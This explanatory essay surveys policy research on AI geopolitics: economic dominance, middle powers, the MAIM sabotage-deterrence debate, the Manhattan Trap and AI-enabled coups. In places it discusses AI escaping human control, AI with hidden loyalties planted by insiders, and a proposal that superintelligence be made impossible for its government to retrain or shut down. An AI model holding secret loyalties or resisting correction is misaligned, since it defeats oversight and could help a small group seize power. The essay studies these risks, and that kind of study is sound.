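No country can make advanced chips alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The United States would still be on course to outgrow the rest, and it would recover quickly if its economy doubled at least once a year. It could also reduce its trade gradually.

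This reply is weakest on timing. The loss is brief only if the economy is already growing explosively, and the economy needs chips to reach that stage. A supplier that withheld its machines early enough could delay the acceleration.

Land and materials on Earth would eventually limit the leader's growth and let others catch up. Davidson suggests the leader might avoid this by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's energy and make a temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with only 60% could take nearly everything by arriving first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so taking these resources would be hard without breaking international norms.

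### RAND's test of the argument

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a formal model of two competing blocs for RAND. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. Each gap can shrink as the follower catches up, but the gaps also feed one another. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. In one illustrative case, if hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the quality gap x and the usage gap z change as follows:

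dx/dt = −0.2x + 0.9z

dz/dt = −0.2z + 0.9x

Each gap would shrink at 20% a year on its own. But if the two gaps are equal, each adds 90% a year to the other, so both grow at 70% a year. A lead can therefore widen even when AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which one bloc had a head start of 3 to 24 months over another. The follower caught up in about 20% of them. In 39 to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the cases where the leader became at least 100 times as rich. Most of the other such cases resulted from the leader continually reinvesting its income in hardware.

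These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters. Sytsma drew the parameters evenly from wide ranges, and a lead reinforces itself in about five eighths of the range for AI quality, so most of the simulations had an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out alliances and political reactions, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely.

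Sytsma tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research. A strong effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Countries that want to influence the outcome would do better to act early.

### Middle powers and the "Vassal's Wager"

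Most countries are neither the leader nor its main rival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) describes middle powers as nations that have substantial institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), from the AI company Conjecture, predicts that a race between superpowers would end with one country gaining a decisive advantage, AI escaping human control and killing or permanently disempowering humanity, or a country that is falling behind starting a major war. The paper argues that middle powers have little chance of winning the race and can't stop it on their own.

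Weaker countries could ally themselves with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy Conjecture's paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If a government gave each of these a 70% chance and treated them as independent, it would estimate the wager's chance of success at about one in three. Even if the wager succeeded, the weaker country would have no recourse against a superpower that violated its sovereignty.

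Conjecture's forecast assumes that countries don't coordinate to prevent dangerous AI, and that access to AI matters far more than anything else. The second assumption is doubtful while the leader still needs other countries' factories and machines. According to the paper, the future is harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate its own research, but middle powers could still lose diplomatic leverage as their economies are automated by American or Chinese companies.

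### Joint projects

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers could compete with each other for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact" (Taipei Times, 2026). The idea gained support in Europe after Washington cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models in June. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to team up with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

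In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers, estimated that a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford this, but they would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no business case, and Washington could try to coerce them into stopping. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

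The projects that have begun are much smaller. In April the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026). Japan's Noetra, with money from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American hardware. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

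In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories". It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings doesn't expect middle powers to match that spending, and recommends that they cooperate on industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where control of the system matters more than its price. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year, so they could support new suppliers by promising to buy from them.

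European governments have succeeded at this kind of cooperation before with Airbus, which had its own capital, binding orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Speed may be a bigger problem than organisation this time. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, just before Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to begin.

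### Supply chains as bargaining power

Some middle powers already control technology or materials that the leading country needs. The Netherlands builds chip-making machines, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory for AI chips, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that controlling an essential part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider. They sort these futures by how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems lead cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can do well by adopting AI quickly. In "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the motive and the ability to restrict access. A country with such control can then make the United States reluctant to cut it off.

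In a 2026 plan for middle powers, also published by Forethought, Davidson proposes that they supply the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI, and be ready to sell chips and equipment to China instead if Washington refuses. The middle powers might later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. He concedes that selling to China is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable.

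According to Brookings, using these supplies to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht worries in *The Awareness Gap* that countries that don't understand how fast AI is moving could come to depend on America's adversaries or try to hinder AI progress.

Their leverage also has limits. American export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, so the US government can obstruct foreign companies' sales of it to China. Chips already in data centres would keep working if new deliveries stopped, and a superintelligence might eventually help the leader build its own machines. The threat is therefore strongest before the leader has superintelligence. Only a few countries can make this threat, since most have no equivalent of ASML.

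### Guaranteed access and alliance with the leader

Countries without such leverage could seek a promise of access. At the G7 summit in June, representatives of several members asked Howard Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Such a status might be worth little, according to Andersson Lipcsey (2026). Anthropic had opened its Mythos programme to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency only ten days before the US government ordered the cut-off.

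Davidson suggests that middle powers could deter a cut-off by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying large stakes in AI companies and becoming customers that those companies depend on. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this kind of bargain in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), calling it "a recipe for further capture" by American laboratories. The objection has some force because a government could seize a data centre it hosts but would still depend on an American company for the next model.

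A country could also commit fully to one superpower. Chatham House describes this as a way for the country to get guaranteed access, security and lower costs without paying to develop its own speciality. But it would leave the country with little to bargain with later.

The United States already leads an alliance for AI supply chains, Pax Silica, with 24 signatories including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China's World AI Cooperation Organization began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both. Brookings cites a draft US State Department letter warning countries that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The wording could cover a joint project among middle powers as well as China's organisation, though it isn't clear whether Washington sent the letter.

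If bargaining fails, Davidson wants middle powers to demand that the leader build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The leader could still get much richer than everyone else. But for this restriction to be binding, its government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Davidson admits that Americans might consider such a permanent transfer of power to AI insane, and that other countries would struggle to verify it. As a first step, middle powers could ask to see the rules that government AI follows and press for military AI that obeys international law.

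### What citizens could expect

A country could lose nearly all its influence and still become rich. If world output rose a hundredfold while a country's share fell from 3% to 0.3%, the country would produce ten times as much as before. How much of this reached its citizens would depend on the leading country's policy toward it and on who owned the machines.

Citizens of an ally would probably get the best AI available outside the leading country, along with the leader's medicines, cheap services and military protection. They might also lose their jobs to companies that paid their profits and taxes abroad, and the Foundation for American Innovation asks how middle powers could support their people if that happened. Allied citizens would have no vote in the leader's elections, and their country could later lose its place in the bloc. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy.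 Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the rest, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could prevent this, so allied citizens would depend on the leader staying committed to it.

Citizens of a neutral country would do best while two superpowers competed for their business and good open models remained available. They could buy from both sides and avoid some of the harm from the rivalry. If one side won, their government would have no alternative supplier. In Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 3*, a Dutch scenario in which open models fall far behind, countries trade sovereignty for access to AI. It describes EU members as "digital colonies". A neutral country with neither important minerals nor a place in the chip supply chain would depend mostly on the winner's generosity.

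Citizens of a rival country would face the greatest uncertainty, because the leader would try to keep its technology from them in particular. They could still grow richer with their own country's AI, but their government would probably spend much of the gain on weapons and security. Nuclear weapons might protect them from invasion but not stop their economy from falling further behind. If the leader later offered to share its technology, it could demand political changes in return, which might free people from a dictatorship or put them under a foreign government they couldn't vote out. Their own government might also endanger them much sooner, by attacking the leader's AI programme before the gap became too large.

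## Sabotage and deterrence by rival governments

The Americans who favoured preventive war in the 1940s wanted to protect a lead, but with superintelligence the country that is behind may have the most reason to attack, because it could lose its independence if it waits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this danger should decide how governments approach the technology. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, when the paper came out.

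*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the kind of Manhattan Project that a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. It calls this a monopoly strategy, in which one country builds superintelligence first and dictates terms to the rest. Satellites could easily spot the enormous data centre the project would need, and missiles could destroy it. The project's supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of the Americans losing control of their AI, rather than act to prevent them.

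Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat works, no government will command a superintelligence alone.

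The paper presents MAIM as the situation the United States and China are already in, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. A reply under their article defended it as both, on the grounds that states can already cripple each other's projects and should try to keep it that way. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks.

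### From espionage to missiles

The responses form a ladder, and a government could stop at any rung if its rival backed down.

| Response | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out how far a project has got, or stealing its models |
| Covert sabotage | Using insiders or hackers to spoil the training of a model without anyone noticing |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power supply |
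| Physical attack | Striking data centres with missiles or other weapons |
| Wider conflict | Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI |

Governments have used some of these methods against nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. Most countries cannot use these methods against a superpower, so MAIM mainly describes relations between the United States, China and perhaps Russia.

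The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, and to put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments could later add inspections and ways to check where chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments not to protect their AI projects too well, since a project that nobody could sabotage would look like a bid for dominance.

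According to the paper, this standoff probably won't last forever. In the best case, several countries would eventually supervise a slow, cautious development of superintelligence and share the benefits.

### Whether the threat would work

Critics have mostly questioned whether rivals could carry out the threat at the right time. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several of these critics.

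Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would recognise the moment to act. It may be very hard to tell from abroad whether a new model is about to give its owner a decisive advantage, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Most people also regard training AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, so a government would need to be very confident before it attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when the stakes are low, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to superintelligence as American ones. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned about an intelligence explosion, supports their point about general awareness of the danger. But a government can understand the danger in theory and still misjudge how close its rival is, especially since developers often can't predict what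 their next model will do.

China might also choose not to attack if sabotage would work against its own plans. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to make better use of them.

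The threshold for an attack is also vague. Hendrycks and Khoja would set it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. The shift from AI agents doing much of a laboratory's engineering to doing all of it would have no clear date.

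Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government that takes down a power grid knows the act is hostile, while a laboratory that gives its AI slightly more independence may think it is doing ordinary research.

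A project might also be too well hidden or too widely dispersed to sabotage. Developers could spread training across many sites or put it underground, and they can usually restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but this only slows the projects down. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

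Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment is harder than this suggests. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are difficult to bury, and moving or protecting them would take time that a country in a race can't easily spare. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project for good, because the threat makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces the leader to spend money on defence. This is a fair reply if the aim is to buy time for negotiations. But if the prize is permanent dominance, a delay of a few months may not make a determined government give up.

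Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. The government could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be much closer to blackmail and much more likely to start a war.

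Even a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. An American threat to respond in kind might not deter them, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's more advanced one. Mazarr and two colleagues feared that mutual threats under such uncertainty could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Taiwan is the most likely place for a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the risk of war there.

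Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from superintelligence itself, since rivals would have reason to attack each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM. They add that agreed warnings and inspections would at least make attacks less sudden. They seem right about the warnings and inspections. Their advice to leave projects open to attack is harder to defend, because in a crisis each government would know that it could still cripple the other's AI and might not get another chance.

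Finally, rivals may not have enough time to act. Abecassis thinks an intelligence explosion might go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before a foreign government could confirm what was happening and agree on a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. That would give rivals more time for sabotage, but also more time to steal the new methods or catch up, so the lead they fear would be less likely to become decisive. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Spies and satellites could monitor these activities more easily, but the world would have to give up or delay many of AI's benefits.

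MIRI also asks why, if states already live under MAIM, they have not visibly threatened or sabotaged AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Covert sabotage might have stayed secret, and governments may not think anyone is close enough to superintelligence yet. For now, MAIM is more useful for understanding what a frightened government could do than for describing current government behavior.

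### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct a similar argument at people who want to race to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions those people make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating.

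If the winner of a race to superintelligence could disarm its rivals, they would see the project as a threat to their existence and might go to war to stop it. An AI able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat the country that built it, so losing control of it would be fatal. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would also leave the least time to make the AI safe. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient superintelligence could destroy the democracy that the race's supporters want to defend.

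Better security can stop rival governments from using spies to copy the project's work and keep up, but it may also lead them to decide that only force will stop the project. Gathering everyone at one secure site also gives rivals a single target.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, but power consumption, construction and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

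Secrecy looks unlikely to work for a project of this size. The argument about an unaware China is weaker. Even if China weren't racing, the United States could want superintelligence for its military or economic value, or fear that China would start later. It might then hope to finish before Beijing understood what was happening. That would still be risky, because a government that learns of the project late may panic.

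### A dilemma of trust

Many people think of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
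|---|---|---|
| A state that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that races gets | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Neither side needs perfect inspections to be that confident. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, each would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back.

The most important payoff is the 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face a war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its democracy. An official who thought alignment was easy and China would back down might put it at 12, which would turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on the assumption that governments want only to survive. Some American advocates hope for more than survival, and a government that values dominance for its own sake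 has a reason to race even if its rival stops. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's hope that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so racing looks safer. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

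Researchers disagree about whether inspections could do that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, which would let inspectors check it without seeing many other secrets. They take this way of judging whether inspections can work from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected. Katzke and Futerman agree with them about AI in general but not about the most advanced projects. The same companies now build frontier models and sell them to millions of customers, so a superintelligence project might be harder to separate from ordinary business than Katzke and Futerman expect.

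### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The cases for racing and for sabotage are both much weaker if superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon argues that it probably can't. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and he thinks this will remain true even if the enemy has much better AI. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that outgrew everyone else still couldn't conquer a nuclear power.

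To disarm a rival in a first strike, a government would have to find all the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons stores at the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could give its government a reliable estimate of the chance of success. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain information may be impossible for any computer, and that the defender could use decoys to make it harder.

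The defender could also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use printed codes. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai. Against a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. A superintelligence might help a country take disputed territory that its rival cared less about, but it wouldn't make it safe to invade that rival's homeland.

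This is a strong argument against expecting a quick and certain disarming strike. It is weaker if the leading country can act before its rivals have taken the precautions Fearon describes. It also concerns military conquest, but a government could fall in other ways, as China's does in the fictional *AI 2027*. Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks such an AI is fanciful. Some of his countermeasures, above all the hidden bombs, would make the world more dangerous even if they preserved deterrence.

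Mazarr doubts for a different reason that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. He expects it to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks new discoveries will take years to become weapons. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest.

Even if Fearon is right, Mueller warns, leaders who wrongly believed that a rival was about to make their missiles useless might still attack.

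### When a trailing state would attack

A simple model shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a trailing state sees a probability *p* that the leader will build a superintelligence the leader can control, and counts living under the leader's domination as a loss of 100. Sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of causing a war, which the trailing state counts as a loss of *W*.

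If the trailing state waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. If it attacks, the leader's chance of success falls by half, but the state also risks war, so its expected loss is 50*p* + 0.2*W*. It should therefore attack if

50*p* > 0.2*W*

If war would be as bad as domination, so that *W* is 100, the state attacks once it thinks the leader has more than a 40% chance of success. If war would be twice as bad as domination, the state waits until it thinks that chance is above 80%.

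Now suppose the leader promises not to use its superintelligence against the trailing state. If the leader keeps the promise, the trailing state loses only 10, for instance because its influence declines. If the trailing state thinks there is an even chance that the leader will keep its word, its expected loss from the leader's victory falls from 100 to 55. If it is 90% confident, the expected loss falls to 19. The table shows how likely an attack must be to succeed before the trailing state would launch one.

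| Cost of war | No promise | Promise believed at 50% | Promise believed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 36% | Never attacks |
| 100 | 40% | 73% | Never attacks |
| 200 | 80% | Never attacks | Never attacks |

The numbers are invented, but they show that even a half-believed promise can prevent an attack. However, if the trailing state would lose only 50 from a war and saw more than a 20% chance that the leader would lose control of an AI that then ruined everyone, it should attack for that reason alone. So the leader would also have to convince the trailing state that the project was safe.

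A promise about how to use a decisive advantage is hard to believe because nobody could force the winner to keep it. A slowdown verified by inspectors would be more credible because it takes effect before anyone has won. If war meant a loss of 100 and the leader made no promise, a slowdown that cut the leader's chance of success from 60% to 30% would be enough to make the trailing state wait.

The leader could also make its project harder to sabotage. If defences reduced the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 20%, the trailing state would never attack at a war cost of 100. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, a dangerously unstable situation. Suppose missiles had an 80% chance of stopping the project and a 60% chance of causing the same war. The trailing state would then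 use them if it thought the leader had more than a 75% chance of success. It might also attack before the leader had finished building its defences.

Mazarr nonetheless prefers protection to mutual vulnerability. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and defend its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the country to be able to withstand attacks and counter new weapons, whoever reaches AGI first.

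Whether governments should protect AI projects or leave them vulnerable depends on how quickly AI could give one country a decisive advantage. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, well-defended projects would give both governments less reason to panic. If an intelligence explosion could give one country that advantage within months, the same defences could force the trailing government to choose between submission and war.

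## What AI loyal to a head of state could do to democracy

Foreign rivals might keep a government with superintelligence from dominating the world, but they would do little to protect its citizens. The main limit on leaders at home is that they need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run their programmes, and taxpayers to pay for both. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit even in an established democracy. They mean AI that is better than top human experts at work such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Some current models come close to this level in hacking, but no country has an army of such robots.

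### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Officers who plan a coup need the rest of the army to stand aside. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the scholar Naunihal Singh, who thinks the plotters' main task is to convince other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, so they often capture a radio station and announce victory. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems to be winning. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

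An elected leader can also seize power from within, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removing the limits on the office one at a time. Davidson calls this an "executive coup". His clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by many observers by 2020. His more recent example is Hungary, where the government gradually removed checks on its power. Leaders who do this depend on a broad coalition, so they have to keep finding justifications their supporters will accept. They can also lose along the way, as when opponents in Venezuela locked up the president for a time.

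Civil servants can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. They can also go to prison for violating someone's rights, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. An AI that cares only about its principal doesn't have that reason. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because American law doesn't treat an AI as a person. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for an existing model.

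### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI that openly obeys whoever holds an office, AI with hidden loyalties, and access to the best AI limited to a few people.

Open loyalty is the simplest kind for heads of state to obtain, because their rank lets them demand it. Today's military AI is designed to follow instructions, while its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If an army kept this design but removed the operators, nobody would check whether orders were legal. Davidson isn't confident that a robot army loyal to the US president would be illegal. He thinks it would go against the intent of the Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military but has no rules for robots. Officials might also train the AI to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. In a crisis with a rival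 power, they would be under pressure to deploy it before settling this.

*AI 2027* describes the danger that AIs could have hidden loyalties and secretly work for a small group. Company leaders have the best opportunity to plant a hidden loyalty, but a senior official in a state project could do it too. Davidson thinks it might only need to be in one in ten military systems, if the other nine did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A president has less need for hidden loyalties, since open loyalty carries no risk of getting caught.

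Exclusive access to the most advanced AI would give a leader better advice than anyone else could get. The leader could ask it which legal loopholes to use, how to split the opposition or how to win the next election. A president could claim such access on grounds of national security, and fewer other people would have access once AI did the work of AI researchers. If progress were fast enough, opponents with a model only a few months older might be hopelessly outmatched. Exclusive access would also make open loyalty easier to achieve, because the leader could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army.

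The evidence for this last danger is mixed. Davidson mentions a University of Zurich experiment in which AI wrote arguments on a Reddit debating forum, often tailored to the other person, and was more persuasive than nearly all the human users. Success in an online debate doesn't show that AI can win a national election. Davidson expected skill at political strategy to develop later, because it is harder to train an AI on problems whose results take years to appear.

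### From election to rule without consent

Several of Forethought's scenarios fit together into one sequence of events. First, a popular president announces that AI will take over much of the work of the executive branch. The AI must put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. The president promises cheaper and faster services, and may well deliver them. Some officials resign in protest, leaving more vacancies for the AI to fill. Congress could still refuse to fund the system or attach conditions to its funding. Courts could block it, and officials who remain could tell the press what the AI is doing.

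The government can then make fuller use of powers it already has. Most states have too few staff to enforce all their laws. With cheap AI labour, a president could examine every tax return, permit and campaign donation, and pursue only the violations committed by opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful, and a judge who suspected political bias would need to compare thousands of cases, most of which never reached court. Journalists and legislators could find the pattern if they had access to the records, so a fight over who can read the AI's logs might matter more at this stage than any one prosecution.

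Next, the president weakens the institutions that could remove him. He appoints loyal judges, puts obedient AI into bodies such as electoral commissions, and uses AI advice that his opponents don't have to win large majorities in the legislature. Elections continue, and he may not need to falsify any votes. In the United States this would be slow, because the states run elections and the Senate has to confirm federal judges. Opposition governors, senators from the president's own party and the voters could still stop him, though by now he knows much more about them than they know about him.

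The armed forces are the last major barrier. During a confrontation with another country, the military replaces many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, and the president insists that the weapons obey their commander-in-chief. Officers and procurement officials could refuse to buy such weapons, or could keep enough human units to resist an illegal order. If they gave in, nobody in uniform could refuse later. Davidson notes that President Trump had trouble getting the military's help against some protests. A president with an army of obedient robots could order them to disperse the protesters.

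After that, the president could ignore a court ruling or dissolve the legislature. Strikes would do little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and even his closest allies would be replaceable. He would probably still avoid bloodshed and keep some appearance of legality, because people are easier to rule when they think the government is legitimate. In Ghana, a military government once handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. A ruler who could run the country without those people would have less reason to give in.

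The early steps are the most believable, since leaders have taken similar ones without AI and can take them in public. The later steps are less certain because they depend on robots that don't exist yet, and the president has to win a series of political fights before he has them. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, including one by an AI company, at roughly 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the obstacles.

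### When the state no longer needs its taxpayers

Democracy could also weaken without anyone planning a coup. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments look after citizens because citizens produce taxable income and can threaten the government's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make people more productive. If AI did nearly all the work, educating a citizen would no longer increase the government's income.

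*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives several reasons why AI could differ from earlier automation, including its ability to do mental work and its importance to national security. Drago and Laine compare AI to oil and suggest watching where governments get their money to notice the change early. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies and their suppliers came to provide similar shares, governments would have less to lose by neglecting everyone else. A government that owned the superintelligence would receive the income directly, without needing to tax a company.

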